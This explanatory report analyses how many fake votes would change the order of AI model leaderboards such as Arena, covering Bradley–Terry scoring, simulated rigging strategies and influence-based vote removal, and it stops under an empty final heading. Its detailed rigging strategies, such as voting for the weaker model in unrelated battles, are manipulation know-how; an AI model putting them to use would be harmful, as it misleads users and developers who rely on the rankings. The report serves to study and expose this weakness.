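# Fake Votes on AI Model Leaderboards: How Few Change the Order, and Whether Research on Fake Reviews Predicts the Number

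## How do votes become a ranking of AI models?

An arena leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models that a website computes from people's votes between two anonymous answers to the same prompt. The best-known one, Arena, began in 2023 as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, called Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena, and took its present name on 28 January 2026. Its main leaderboard ranks large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

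Anyone can vote on these leaderboards, sincerely or not. A fake vote goes to whichever side helps a chosen model, regardless of which answer the voter prefers. Researchers' estimates of how many fake votes it would take to change the order range from a handful to thousands. Part of that spread comes from counting different things, so the details of how a vote becomes a rank matter. Researchers had earlier studied much the same question about fake ratings in recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products to customers.

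### From a prompt to a vote

Arena's *How It Works* explains that a user types a prompt, two models with hidden names each write an answer, and the user votes for the better one before the site reveals the names. Each comparison is called a battle. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), the same two models keep answering follow-up prompts until the user votes, and the site then draws new models for the next prompt.

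Arena counts only votes cast while the models' names are hidden toward the ranking, according to its *FAQ*. It leaves out votes from the mode in which users pick two models by name to compare. A third mode, ordinary chat with one model, used to produce no votes, but in March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of these chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. These votes have counted since 12 May, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

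Arena states no limit on how often one person may vote, and in its FAQ it invites users to submit as many prompts and votes as they like. But it excludes some votes from the ranking. In July 2025 Arena reported that its filter for heavily repeated prompts alone removed about 10% of submitted votes. It also runs other filters, some of which target manipulation.

### The Bradley–Terry score

Counting wins would be the obvious way to rank the models, but it would be unfair. Models face different opponents, and one that had mostly met weak rivals would look strong. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a method for ranking players from paired contests that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each AI model $i$ gets a number $\theta_i$, its Bradley–Terry score, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that one model beats the other:

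$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

Two models with equal scores are each predicted to win half the time. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score changes none of them. Whoever runs the ranking therefore has to fix one model's score at a set value.

Nobody observes these scores directly. Arena infers them by maximum likelihood, which means searching for the set of scores that would have made the recorded votes most probable. Let $p_n$ be the probability that the first model wins battle $n$, and let $y_n$ be 1 if it did win and 0 if it lost. The fitted scores are the ones that maximize

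$$\prod_{n=1}^{N} p_n^{\,y_n}\,(1-p_n)^{\,1-y_n}$$

over all $N$ battles. With only two models one can solve this by hand: if the first won 600 of 1,000 battles, the best fit puts its win probability at 0.6. With hundreds of models no set of scores will match every pair exactly. The solution then balances each model's total wins against the total that the scores predict for the battles it fought.

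A vote's pull on the two models' scores is $y_n - p_n$, the gap between the actual result and the result predicted from the scores. If a model had a 90% chance of winning, a win pulls its score up with a force of 0.1, while a loss pulls it down with a force of 0.9. Upsets, whether real or fake, therefore move the ranking most.

Voters can also declare a tie. In the version of Arena that Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, each win or loss counted as two matches with the same result, and each tie counted as one win and one loss. This amounts to setting $y_n$ to one half in the formula above. A tie between models with different scores therefore lowers the higher-scoring model's score, because its predicted chance of winning was above one half.

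The numbers on the website look different from $\theta$, because Arena stretches and shifts them onto a scale borrowed from chess ratings. On that scale a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so for displayed scores $R_i$ and $R_j$

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

A model rated 10 points above another has a win probability of about 51.4%, since $1/(1 + 10^{-10/400}) \approx 0.514$. Huang and colleagues write the conversion from scores to ratings as 400 times the score plus a constant, which works for scores expressed in powers of ten. Using the same 10/400 in the formula with $e$ would wrongly give 50.6%. The constant comes from fixing one model's rating. In the version they describe, Arena fixed Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an older model from the French company Mistral, at 1,114 points. The conversion does not change the order of the models.

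The top scores on the leaderboard are close together. On the main text board for 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and the model in fifteenth place had 1,493 (Arena, 2026). The win probabilities below are calculated from the formula and count a tie as half a win.

| Gap in points | Probability that the higher model wins | Where such a gap occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | sixth and seventh place |
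| 7 | 51.0% | first and second place |
| 34 | 54.9% | first and fifteenth place |
| 222 | 78.2% | Gemini 4 Carbon and the small model Granite 4.1 8B |

Among the top fifteen models, half of the score gaps between adjacent models were one point or less. Voters can hardly tell apart two models with scores this close, but the leaderboard still ranks one above the other.

People often call these numbers Elo scores, after the chess system. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leaderboard Hacking* that Elo gives recent games more weight, while Bradley–Terry weights old and new comparisons equally, a difference that matters for fake votes.

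Arena's live calculation adds several adjustments to the textbook version. It corrects for the style of an answer, and since May 2026 it has also corrected for two biases that Arena found in the converted chats. Voters there favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when the earlier part of the chat came from the same company. Since July 2025, Arena has also weighted battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear, so that models with long records do not dominate the fit. A simple tally of fake votes is therefore incomplete, because a vote in a rare kind of battle counts for more than a vote in a common kind.

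### Why a vote between two models can move a third

All the scores are calculated together, so a vote can change the rank of a model that wasn't in that battle. Suppose three models, A, B and C, have fought 100 battles per pair. A and B split their battles evenly, A beat C 60 times, and B beat C 61 times. When every pair has met equally often, the Bradley–Terry order is the order of total wins, so B leads with 111 to A's 110. If two of B's wins over C are changed to losses, B's total drops to 109 and A takes first place.

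In that example, A's score stays the same and B's falls below it. When some pairs have been compared more often than others, A's score can change too. In the extreme case where A has only been compared with C, the votes determine A's score only relative to C's, so any vote for C over B raises A's score along with C's. Real leaderboards fall between these two cases because Arena does not draw all pairs equally often.

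Fleisig and colleagues connect this to a much older voting rule, the Borda count, in which each voter ranks all the candidates and a candidate earns points according to how many others are ranked below it. Earlier research had shown that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to many people's preferences amounts to taking a Borda count. That rule has a long-known weakness: supporters of A can hurt B by ranking some third candidate, C, above B, even if they believe B is better. On a leaderboard, they can do the same by voting for C in a battle between B and C, but they must know, or guess well, which anonymous answer came from which model.

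This means that an attacker trying to change the rank of one model, the target model, can use far more battles than those in which that model appears. Simulation is needed to find out how much the extra battles help.

### Rank by points and rank by interval

Huang and colleagues define a model's rank as its position when the scores are sorted from highest to lowest. This point rank doesn't show how uncertain the scores are. Suppose two models are 10 points apart and have met in 1,000 battles. The higher-scoring model should win about 514 of them, 14 more than half. But if the two were equally good, chance alone would typically move the number of wins about 16 above or below 500, so the lead could easily be luck. If these two models were the whole leaderboard, reversing only 15 votes would also swap their order, because 514 wins would become 499.

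Arena therefore publishes confidence intervals, ranges within which the true score plausibly lies. It used to compute them by refitting the scores on many random resamples of the votes. In July 2025 it switched to a direct formula, which it found gave nearly the same intervals with much less computing. Under the usual rule for interval rank, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so models with overlapping intervals can share a rank. When Arena began weighting battles, the intervals widened, and it warned that more models would tie.

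The two kinds of rank can differ widely on a small board. LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) shows a board dated 21 December 2025 with 52,096 votes and 178 models. A model from the Chinese company Baidu ranked first by points, with a score of 1,503, but it had only 179 votes and a margin of error of 47 points each way. The board gave its plausible range of ranks as 1 to 38. A Google model one point behind had 425 votes and a margin of 31, and another in third place had 1,111 votes and a margin of 21. Halving the margin takes roughly four times as many votes.

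"Changing the ranking" can therefore mean changing the models' order by points or changing their rank by interval. On the November text board, the models in third and fourth place both showed 1,512 points, but the page still listed one above the other. A shift of less than one point would swap them. Ranked by interval, they would most likely be tied both before and after the swap. Interval rank can also change after a very small shift if two intervals barely touch. Still, a study that counts every swap in point rank as a success will tend to report fewer fake votes needed than a study that requires a statistically clear lead.

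### Arena's size and what depends on its order

The text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 listed 427 models and used 9,241,799 votes, according to Arena. In January 2026, LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* put the total across the whole platform at 50 million votes, covering text, images, video, search and web development. By June, chief executive and co-founder Anastasios Angelopoulos reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors in *$100M in eight months*.

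The number of fake votes is best compared with the total for the board being attacked, rather than with the 82 million figure. The text board has about nine million votes, while a board for one language or one kind of task may have well under a hundred thousand. Since August 2025, Arena has included in these totals battles with models that no longer appear on the list, because those battles still help to rank the models that remain.

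Arena's business has grown along with its votes. It sells evaluations to AI developers and other companies, and Angelopoulos put its revenue at an annual rate of $100 million eight months after sales began. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported that this income depends on how much customers use the service and is not recurring. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors put in another $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January.

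Companies with models on the leaderboard have a financial stake in the order. According to Fleisig and colleagues, it influences which model people choose, the publicity a company gets, funding decisions and, eventually, revenue. Votes can also affect the models themselves, because Arena shares some of its users' feedback with developers, who use it to improve their products. These effects explain why someone might want to cheat and why a seven-point lead could be worth paying for, but they don't show that anyone has cheated.

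### What "few" can mean

A claim that "few" fake votes can change a ranking may refer to a number of votes, a share of all votes, or a number of people. A thousand votes are about 0.01% of the November text board, but 1.9% of the 52,096-vote board from December 2025. As percentages, the first attack sounds trivial and the second substantial, though both take about 17 hours of work at one vote a minute.

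Arena sets no stated limit on votes per user, so a thousand votes could in principle come from one person or from a hundred people casting ten each. We can't infer from the number of votes how many accounts an attacker would need to avoid standing out, because that depends more on the leaderboard's defenses than on the mathematics of the ranking.

Percentages of votes are especially likely to mislead when they come from a research data set. Fleisig and colleagues ran their simulations on a public release of somewhat more than 100,000 Arena votes, covering 55 models, and let the attacker add up to 10,000 votes. Those 10,000 votes are roughly 10% of their data but would be about 0.1% of the live text board. Estimates for the live board therefore differ almost a hundredfold depending on whether a reader applies the percentage or the number of votes, and further evidence is needed to tell which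 estimate is closer.

The number of interactions is a separate quantity, and it can be the largest of all. An interaction is any battle a user opens, whether or not they vote. The difference between interactions and votes hardly matters for an honest visitor, but an attacker who wants to vote only when the target model appears has to keep opening battles until it does. If a site draws evenly from $M$ models, a given model appears in a fraction $2/M$ of battles. With 55 models, that is about one battle in 27, so a thousand votes on the target model would take around 27,500 interactions. At a minute per battle, that is about 19 days without a break, compared with 17 hours if every battle included the target.

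If the site doesn't draw models evenly, that figure can be higher or lower, depending on how often the site serves the target model. Mistakes in recognizing the target model raise the figure. The attacker has to identify it from its answer, because the names appear only after the vote. Arena's totals show between eight and nine conversations for every vote, but many of those conversations were ordinary chats with nothing to vote on, so the totals are of little use for estimating how many battles normally end without a vote.

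## How many fake votes does it take in simulations?

Researchers estimate the number by adding fake votes for or against a target model to a file of real Arena votes, recalculating all the scores and measuring how far the model moves. This doesn't affect the live leaderboard. The votes involve models that their makers have since replaced, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the counts below come from historical data. The simulations also assume that an attacker can often recognize a model from its answers.

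The published totals range from a few hundred votes to 20,000. Much of that variation arises because researchers define "vote" differently.

### Voting only when the target appears

In the simplest attack, target-only voting, the attacker votes only in battles that include the target model. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) simulated this attack on 1,670,250 Arena votes from 477,322 users. They are a different team from Huang, Shen and colleagues, whose work on dropped votes came up earlier. Arena's team supplied the simulation software, and Angelopoulos is a co-author of the paper.

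The simulated attacker recognized the target model with 95% accuracy, with equal false positive and false negative rates. The program refitted the scores and checked the target's rank after every 1,000 interactions, so the interaction counts are multiples of 1,000. The first table covers the five models that were then at the top. Each cell gives the number of fake votes needed to move the model to that rank, with the number of interactions in parentheses.

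| Model and starting place | Honest votes | To 1st | To 2nd | To 3rd | To 4th | To 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, 1st | 14,514 | – | 557 (35,000) | 748 (48,000) | 1,315 (82,000) | 1,315 (82,000) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2nd | 20,071 | 696 (45,000) | – | 454 (29,000) | 1,230 (78,000) | 1,260 (80,000) |
| GPT-4o, 3rd | 77,509 | 1,668 (110,000) | 903 (60,000) | – | 3,125 (196,000) | 3,756 (237,000) |
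| GPT-4o mini, 4th | 19,307 | 1,880 (120,000) | 1,401 (30,000) | 1,236 (24,000) | – | 163 (10,000) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th | 47,703 | 3,127 (206,000) | 2,809 (184,000) | 2,367 (144,000) | 322 (18,000) | – |

Lifting Claude 3.5 Sonnet by one place took 322 votes, and lifting it to first took 3,127. The second step up took 2,045 of those votes, the third 442 and the fourth 318. Claude and GPT-4o mini must have had nearly equal scores, with a wide gap between them and third place. The number of votes needed to gain a place depends on the score gap, which may be a fraction of a point or many points.

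Opening battles also takes more work than voting. The attacker had to open 18,000 battles to raise Claude by one place and 206,000 to raise it to first. At one minute per battle, that would take 12.5 days and 143 days without a break.

Most cells of the table work out to between 60 and 66 interactions per vote. This is close to the expected ratio, because a site that draws evenly from 129 models shows each one in one of every 64.5 battles. Two of GPT-4o mini's figures are probably mistakes, because they work out to only 19 and 21 interactions per vote. At the usual ratio, its moves to third and second place would have taken about 79,000 and 90,000 interactions, not the printed 24,000 and 30,000.

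The steady ratio also suggests that the vote counts leave out votes cast when the attacker mistakes another model for the target. The target is absent from more than 98% of battles, so an attacker who wrongly identifies it in 5% of those would make about three false identifications for every correct one. If the attacker voted on all of them, moving Claude up one place would take about 1,200 votes, most of them cast in battles without Claude.

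Huang, Nasr and colleagues write that moving a model one place up or down takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but their table has two exceptions. Raising GPT-4o mini one place took 1,236 votes, and lowering GPT-4o one place took 3,125. Across the eight one-place moves among the top five, the median is about 630 votes. The abstract's figure of "roughly a thousand votes" is therefore fair as an order of magnitude, though the GPT-4o move took about three times as many.

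Fake votes can swap two neighboring models by pushing the lower one up or the higher one down. In all four neighboring pairs at the top, it took fewer fake votes to move whichever model had fewer honest votes. In the clearest example, pushing down GPT-4o, which had 77,509 honest votes, took two and a half times as many fake votes as pushing up GPT-4o mini, which had 19,307.

Models at the bottom of the board had far fewer votes, and they moved more easily.

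| Model and starting place | Honest votes | To 125th | To 126th | To 127th | To 128th | To 129th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B, 125th | 4,995 | – | 131 (9,000) | 340 (25,000) | 538 (38,000) | 574 (40,000) |
| FastChat-T5-3B, 126th | 4,304 | 150 (10,000) | – | 259 (16,000) | 427 (26,000) | 476 (29,000) |
| StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, 127th | 3,334 | 306 (20,000) | 213 (14,000) | – | 162 (11,000) | 303 (20,000) |
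| Dolly-v2-12B, 128th | 3,484 | 508 (30,000) | 445 (24,000) | 211 (16,000) | – | 158 (10,000) |
| LLaMA-13B, 129th | 2,443 | 381 (24,000) | 321 (20,000) | 255 (15,000) | 126 (10,000) | – |

LLaMA-13B, in last place, rose four places with 381 votes, about an eighth of what Claude needed for the same climb. Huang, Nasr and colleagues report that an upward move at the bottom takes, on average, 30% as many votes as one at the top. But the moves in the two tables average 292 votes at the bottom and 1,641 at the top, which is 18%. In a longer run of 85,000 interactions, LLaMA-13B climbed 50 places, more than a third of the board, with 1,304 votes, fewer than GPT-4o needed to move from third place to first.

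Recognition errors made little difference to these totals. The 50-place climb took 1,246 votes with perfect recognition and 1,383 with 90% accuracy. The interactions rose more, from 80,000 to 100,000. The attacker's behavior in battles without the target also mattered little. Claude's climb to first took 206,000 interactions if the attacker abstained in those battles, and between 192,000 and 196,000 if the attacker voted at random or declared ties.

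### Voting in every battle

An attacker who abstains in more than 98% of battles misses many chances to help the target, because votes in battles between its rivals can also help it. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested how much an attacker gains by also using these votes, a method they call omnipresent rigging (every-battle voting in this report).

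The researchers used about 1.7 million Arena votes on 129 models. They treated 90% of the votes as the honest record and used the rest to simulate other visitors' votes during an attack. They built two versions of every-battle voting. In the first, the attacker uses the full record of past votes to calculate how each possible vote would change the scores, then picks the one that most helps the target against the model one place ahead. In the second, the attacker sees only the public scores and has to estimate the effect of each vote.

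The main experiment had six target models, including Llama-2-13B-Chat, Vicuna-7B and Gemma-2-9B. On average, the six started in 92nd place. The attacker knew every model's name. The next table shows the average number of places gained.

| Battles opened | Target-only voting, abstaining otherwise | Every-battle voting, full record | Every-battle voting, public scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
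| 10,000 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 30,000 | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 22 | 21 |

Min and colleagues summarize that 20,000 votes gain the target about 4 places with target-only voting and about 10 with every-battle voting. The target-only figure averages four variants of what the attacker does when the target is absent. Abstaining and voting as an ordinary visitor would each gained 5 places, random votes gained 3, and ties gained 2. Every-battle voting has the largest relative advantage in small attacks. It gained five times as many places as the abstaining attacker at 5,000 battles, but less than twice as many at 50,000.

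The researchers then made the attack harder in several ways. When the attacker could not identify the models in half of the battles, every-battle voting still raised the target by 4 to 6 places, while target-only voting raised it by 0 to 3. When the site never showed the target at all, every-battle voting raised it by 5 or 6 places, which is the clearest evidence that votes between other models can raise the target by themselves. Target-only voting then had no battles involving the target to rig, and two of its variants lowered the target by three places because their ties and random votes in other battles helped its rivals.

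Honest votes arriving during the attack had almost no effect. With 100,000 honest votes added, every-battle voting gained 8 to 10 places instead of 9 to 10. But those votes increased the honest record by less than 7%, so the test shows only that an attack survives some weeks of normal traffic on a large board, not what happens when the board doubles in size.

The choice of target mattered more than any of these obstacles. Min and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 22 models that Huang, Nasr and colleagues had used, most of which ranked much higher than the six they tested first. The average gain fell to about 2 places with every-battle voting and 1 with target-only voting. GPT-4o mini, in fourth place, did not move under any strategy.

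The two sets of simulations agree reasonably well. By the corrected ratio above, GPT-4o mini would have needed about 79,000 interactions to rise one place, so an attack of around 20,000 should fail. GPT-4o needed 60,000, and target-only voting left it in third place, although one version of every-battle voting raised it to second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed 18,000, so it was a borderline case. It rose to fourth place under both versions of every-battle voting and under one of the four target-only variants.

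### A more realistic trial with 25 models

In the main experiment, the attacker knew the models' names. In a case study by Min and colleagues, the attacker instead used a program that guessed which of 25 models had written an answer and was right about four times in five. They limited the data to those 25 models and about 23,000 votes on English prompts, and let other visitors vote at the same time.

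Every-battle voting with the full record lifted the four target models by 5 places on average. With only the public scores, it lifted them by about 3. Target-only voting lifted them by a little under 2, even though the researchers assumed the target could be recognized perfectly. Vicuna-7B moved most, from 21st to 12th, while Qwen1.5-14B-Chat rose only 2 or 3 places under the stronger version. Without an attack, ordinary new votes moved the models by one place at most.

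The two versions of every-battle voting gave different results here, though not in the main experiment. With imperfect recognition and a small board, access to past votes added about two places to the gain. An outsider without those votes did only slightly better than a target-only voter. The results table does not give the number of fake votes, so it is unclear how many these gains required.

Min and colleagues also tested the attack with a correction for answer length, an early form of the style correction Arena uses today. The average gain stayed at about 4 places, and Vicuna-7B rose by as many as 13, more than on the uncorrected leaderboard.

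### Are hundreds of votes enough?

In the abstract of the published version, Min and colleagues write that voting in every battle can improve rankings with "only hundreds of new votes." But the smallest experiment for which they tabulate vote numbers used 5,000 votes and moved a model up five places.

The claim may still be true for a gain of one place. The first 5,000 votes raised a model five places, and the next 5,000 raised it only one more. If the first of those places took the fewest votes, a few hundred could have been enough for some models. But the tabulated results are for an average model in 92nd place, where the boards are crowded and the records short, so they don't support the idea that hundreds of votes would reorder the top.

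In the same study's simulations, most of the top ten models rose by two places or fewer, and several did not move at all. Huang, Shen and colleagues overstate these results when they cite the study as evidence that a few hundred manipulated votes out of 1.7 million can significantly change the top model rankings.

### A smaller board

Fleisig and colleagues simulated every-battle voting on their smaller file, which has 55 models, and recorded the best rank each model reached. Their attacker also knew the models' names.

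They compared two methods. In the first, which is close to the full-record version above, the attacker works out before each vote which result would help the target most. The second is a fixed rule that takes almost no computing. The attacker votes for the target when it appears, and otherwise for the weaker model. This rule works because upsets change the scores most, and a strong model's defeat usually lowers the score of one of the target's rivals.

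Many of the models could rise two or three places with fewer than 2,000 fake votes, under 2% of the honest total. With up to 10,000 votes, the first method lifted one model by 20 places and 23 of the 55 by more than ten. Every model below second place could gain at least one place. The fixed rule raised a model by at most 15 places, but it worked better near the top, bringing 15 models into the top five compared with eight for the first method. Choosing the best vote at each step evidently does not produce the best final result, since a vote that helps little now may make a larger gain possible later.

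The figure of 20 places is the maximum across 55 models, so it isn't comparable to the average of 10 that Min and colleagues found. Some models gained only a place or two from any method. To find out why, Fleisig and colleagues fitted a regression to the gains and found that the best predictor was the number of models scoring up to 50 points above the target. A small rise in score can move a model past many rivals if they are clustered just above it, but past none if there is a gap. The regression accounted for about two thirds of the variation among the models it was fitted to, but they did not test it on other leaderboards.

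This agrees with the first simulation, where the number of votes Claude needed to move up one place varied. It also means that the number of votes needed per place depends as much on how close the scores are as on the attacker's method.

### The counts on one scale

Min and colleagues use "votes" to mean the battles an attacker opens, which Huang, Nasr and colleagues call interactions. Min and colleagues note this difference in a footnote. The 322 votes in one paper and the 20,000 in the other are therefore counts of different things. The table below gives both quantities for each simulation. For target-only voting in the second study, the number of votes cast is calculated from the fact that a model on a board of 129 appears in about 310 of 20,000 battles.

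| Simulation | Battles opened | Fake votes cast | Share of honest votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues, target-only, 5th-ranked model | 18,000 | 322 | 0.02% | up 1 place |
| The same model | 206,000 | 3,127 | 0.19% | up 4 places |
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues, target-only, last-ranked model | 24,000 | 381 | 0.02% | up 4 places |
| The same model | 85,000 | 1,304 | 0.08% | up 50 places |
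| Min and colleagues, target-only, six models | 20,000 | about 310 | 0.02% | up 5 places on average |
| Min and colleagues, every-battle, six models | 5,000 | up to 5,000 | 0.3% | up 5 places on average |
| The same models | 20,000 | up to 20,000 | 1.3% | up 10 places on average |
| Fleisig and colleagues, every-battle, many of 55 models | under 2,000 | under 2,000 | under 2% | up 2 to 3 places |
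| Fleisig and colleagues, every-battle, best case of 55 models | up to 10,000 | up to 10,000 | about 10% | up 20 places |

On this scale, the first two studies no longer conflict. About 300 target-only votes moved a high-ranked model by one place and a lower-ranked one by four or five. In both cases, the attacker opened roughly 20,000 battles to cast those votes.

The table also shows that every-battle voting is more efficient per battle, but not per fake vote. It gained five places after 5,000 battles, while target-only voting needed 20,000. But it used up to 5,000 fake votes, about sixteen times the roughly 310 that target-only voting used. Every-battle voting therefore saves the attacker waiting time but leaves a record of many more votes. Which method is more practical depends on whether a site limits votes or battles.

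Percentages are no easier to apply from one leaderboard to another. In one simulation, fake votes equal to 1.3% of the honest votes raised a model ten places on average. In another, just under 2% raised a model two or three places. The first leaderboard had more than twice as many models, so there were more places to gain within the same range of scores. In further tests, Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of fake votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of honest votes.

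Lower counts are possible. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) reports moving chosen models with fewer actions than every-battle voting, by estimating how much each comparison affects the ranking. However, the framework covers removing and reversing votes as well as adding them, and an ordinary visitor can only add votes.

### Careless votes

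Some visitors may vote without reading the responses, and if their votes moved the ranking as much as deliberate fake votes, it would be hard to blame any particular shift on an attacker. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) compares the two kinds of vote using 55,000 Arena votes covering 64 models.

They first replaced a share of all votes with random ones and tracked the ranks of three models. With 10% of votes replaced, Llama-2-13B-Chat rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7B-Instruct fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7B-Chat stayed in 21st. With 1% replaced, only one of the three moved, by two places.

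Then they simulated an attacker who voted for one of these models whenever it appeared, in the same shares of the data. At 10%, the three models rose from 21st to 17th, 39th to 28th and 36th to 29th. The table lists the second gain as nine places, although the ranks differ by eleven. These gains may have taken few votes. The three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the battles, so if the attacker took part in a random tenth of all battles, at most about 550 of those involved any of the three.

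Deliberate votes gained seven places on average, while careless votes produced no average change. Random votes pull every model's record toward an even split, which narrows the gaps between scores without favoring any model. Places then change by chance, most easily where models have similar scores and few votes. As a leaderboard collects more votes, the effects of random votes tend to cancel out, while those of votes that push rankings in the same direction add up.

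The small runs are too noisy to tell the two apart. When the attacker voted for Llama-2-7B-Chat in 1% of the data, the model fell from 21st to 23rd. Extra wins should never lower a model's place, so a shift of two places in this file can come from noise in the simulation. Zhao and colleagues also had no way to estimate how many of Arena's real visitors vote carelessly, so the 10% is an assumption.

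## Why do some studies find that fewer than ten votes are enough?

The simulated attacks needed hundreds or thousands of fake votes, but two other studies report that changing between two and nine votes can put a different model in first place. Instead of simulating an attacker, these studies mostly start from a finished file of votes and search for the smallest change that reverses the order of two models. The result is a worst-case count, which assumes that someone can see every vote and choose which ones to remove, reverse or add.

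On a board with two models, you can work out this count by hand. In the earlier example of a leader with 514 wins in 1,000 battles, reversing 15 votes was enough to change the order, while removing or adding votes would take 29. Each reversal changes the gap by two wins instead of one, because it takes a win from one model and gives it to the other. With dozens of models, the problem is much harder. There are about 1.65 billion ways to pick two votes from a file of 57,477, and testing each pair would require refitting all the scores.

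### Finding the votes that matter

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues avoid this by adapting a method that statisticians use to test whether a finding depends on a few data points. It has four steps:

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes and pick two models on either side of the place in question, such as first and second. The search tries the pair with the smallest score gap first.
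2. Estimate, for every vote, how far the gap between these two models would move if that vote disappeared. This estimate is the vote's influence.
3. Sort the votes by influence and select the ones whose removal would close the gap most.
4. Delete the selected votes, fit all the scores again and check whether the order changed.

For a leader $a$ and a runner-up $b$, removing vote $n$ changes the gap $\theta_a-\theta_b$ by approximately

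$$-(y_n-p_n)\,(e_a-e_b)^{\top}H^{-1}x_n$$

The first factor, $y_n-p_n$, is the difference between the vote's result and the model's prediction, the same quantity that adjusts the scores during fitting. The vector $x_n$ identifies the two models compared, with 1 for the first, −1 for the second and 0 for all others, and $e_a-e_b$ identifies the leader and the runner-up in the same way. The matrix $H$ describes how tightly all the votes together constrain the scores. One more vote barely changes the score of a model that has already had many close battles.

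The method estimates the effect of removing several votes by adding up their influences. This is an approximation, because each removal slightly changes the influence of the remaining votes. The new fit in step 4 checks whether removing the selected votes actually changes first place, and it did in all nine data sets that Huang, Shen and colleagues tested. But the method can miss a smaller set that would also work, for example when several votes matter little individually but a lot together. Each count is therefore enough to change first place, but it may not be the minimum.

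### Why upsets have the most influence

Unlikely results affect the scores most, so removing the runner-up's loss to a weak model raises its score far more than removing a loss to a strong one. A vote between the leader and the runner-up moves each score only about half as much as a complete upset against a third model would, but it moves the two scores in opposite directions, so the gap between them changes by about as much as it would after that upset.

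Huang, Shen and colleagues print the formula with an extra factor, $p_n(1-p_n)$, which would make extreme upsets count for very little. That factor does not follow from the way the scores are fitted, and *A Unified Perturbation Framework*, by Hosna Oyarhoseini, Jimmy Lin and Amir-Hossein Karimi, gives the formula without it. The factor is probably a misprint, because the two votes chosen by Huang, Shen and colleagues' search were upsets.

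Both votes went against GPT-4-0125-preview, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4. In one battle, a user asked how to write Python classes that others can install, and preferred an incomplete answer from Vicuna-13B, a small open model. In the other, a user asked for C++ projects for a student's CV and preferred the answer from StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 45th. The researchers asked GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, to compare the answers, and both times it chose the one the user had rejected. This makes the votes unusual, but it isn't evidence that they were fake.

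Removing the two votes swapped the top two models, GPT-4-0125-preview and GPT-4-1106-preview. The paper's main results list 0125 as the original leader, but its passages on the two votes mostly list 1106. The original leader must have been 1106, because both votes were losses by 0125, and deleting a model's losses can only help it against its rivals.

### The counts

The next table shows the smallest number of votes that each study found was enough to change first place. Vision Arena, WebDev Arena and Search Arena are specialized boards from the same platform as Chatbot Arena. MT-bench is a set of 80 carefully written questions on which 58 expert judges, mostly graduate students, compared six models. When votes were added, the search could select both the pair of models and the winner.

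| Data | Votes or games | Removals, Huang, Shen and colleagues | Removals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversals | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 | none found |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 | none found |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | – | – | – |
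| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 | none found |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 | 55 |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Removing only two votes changes the leader on Chatbot Arena mainly because the top two models' scores are so close. When Huang, Shen and colleagues excluded the second-placed model from the data, changing the leader took 38 removals, and when they excluded the second to fifth models, it took 63. Lower down, where scores were even closer, removing one vote swapped the models in 10th and 11th place, and removing a different one swapped those in 20th and 21st. Rankings outside AI can also depend on a few results. In the basketball data, 17 of almost 110,000 results decided which team had the highest score. A 2026 keynote abstract on the same research attributes this sensitivity to the signal-to-noise ratio, which here means the size of a gap in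 scores compared with the randomness of individual votes.

In their conference slides, Huang, Shen and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data overturns it. Only MT-bench and tennis pass that test. But the test is harder to pass for boards with many models. If models are paired evenly, each one appears in one battle in three on a board with six models but only one in 32 on a board with 64, so most votes on the larger board have little to do with which model comes first.

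The researchers suggest that MT-bench's ranking is harder to change because of its expert judges and careful questions. The experts may matter less than the other differences. When an AI model judged the MT-bench answers, changing the leader still required removing 40 of 2,400 judgments, or 1.7%. That leaderboard had no human experts, but it also had well-chosen questions and few models.

### Why the two studies disagree

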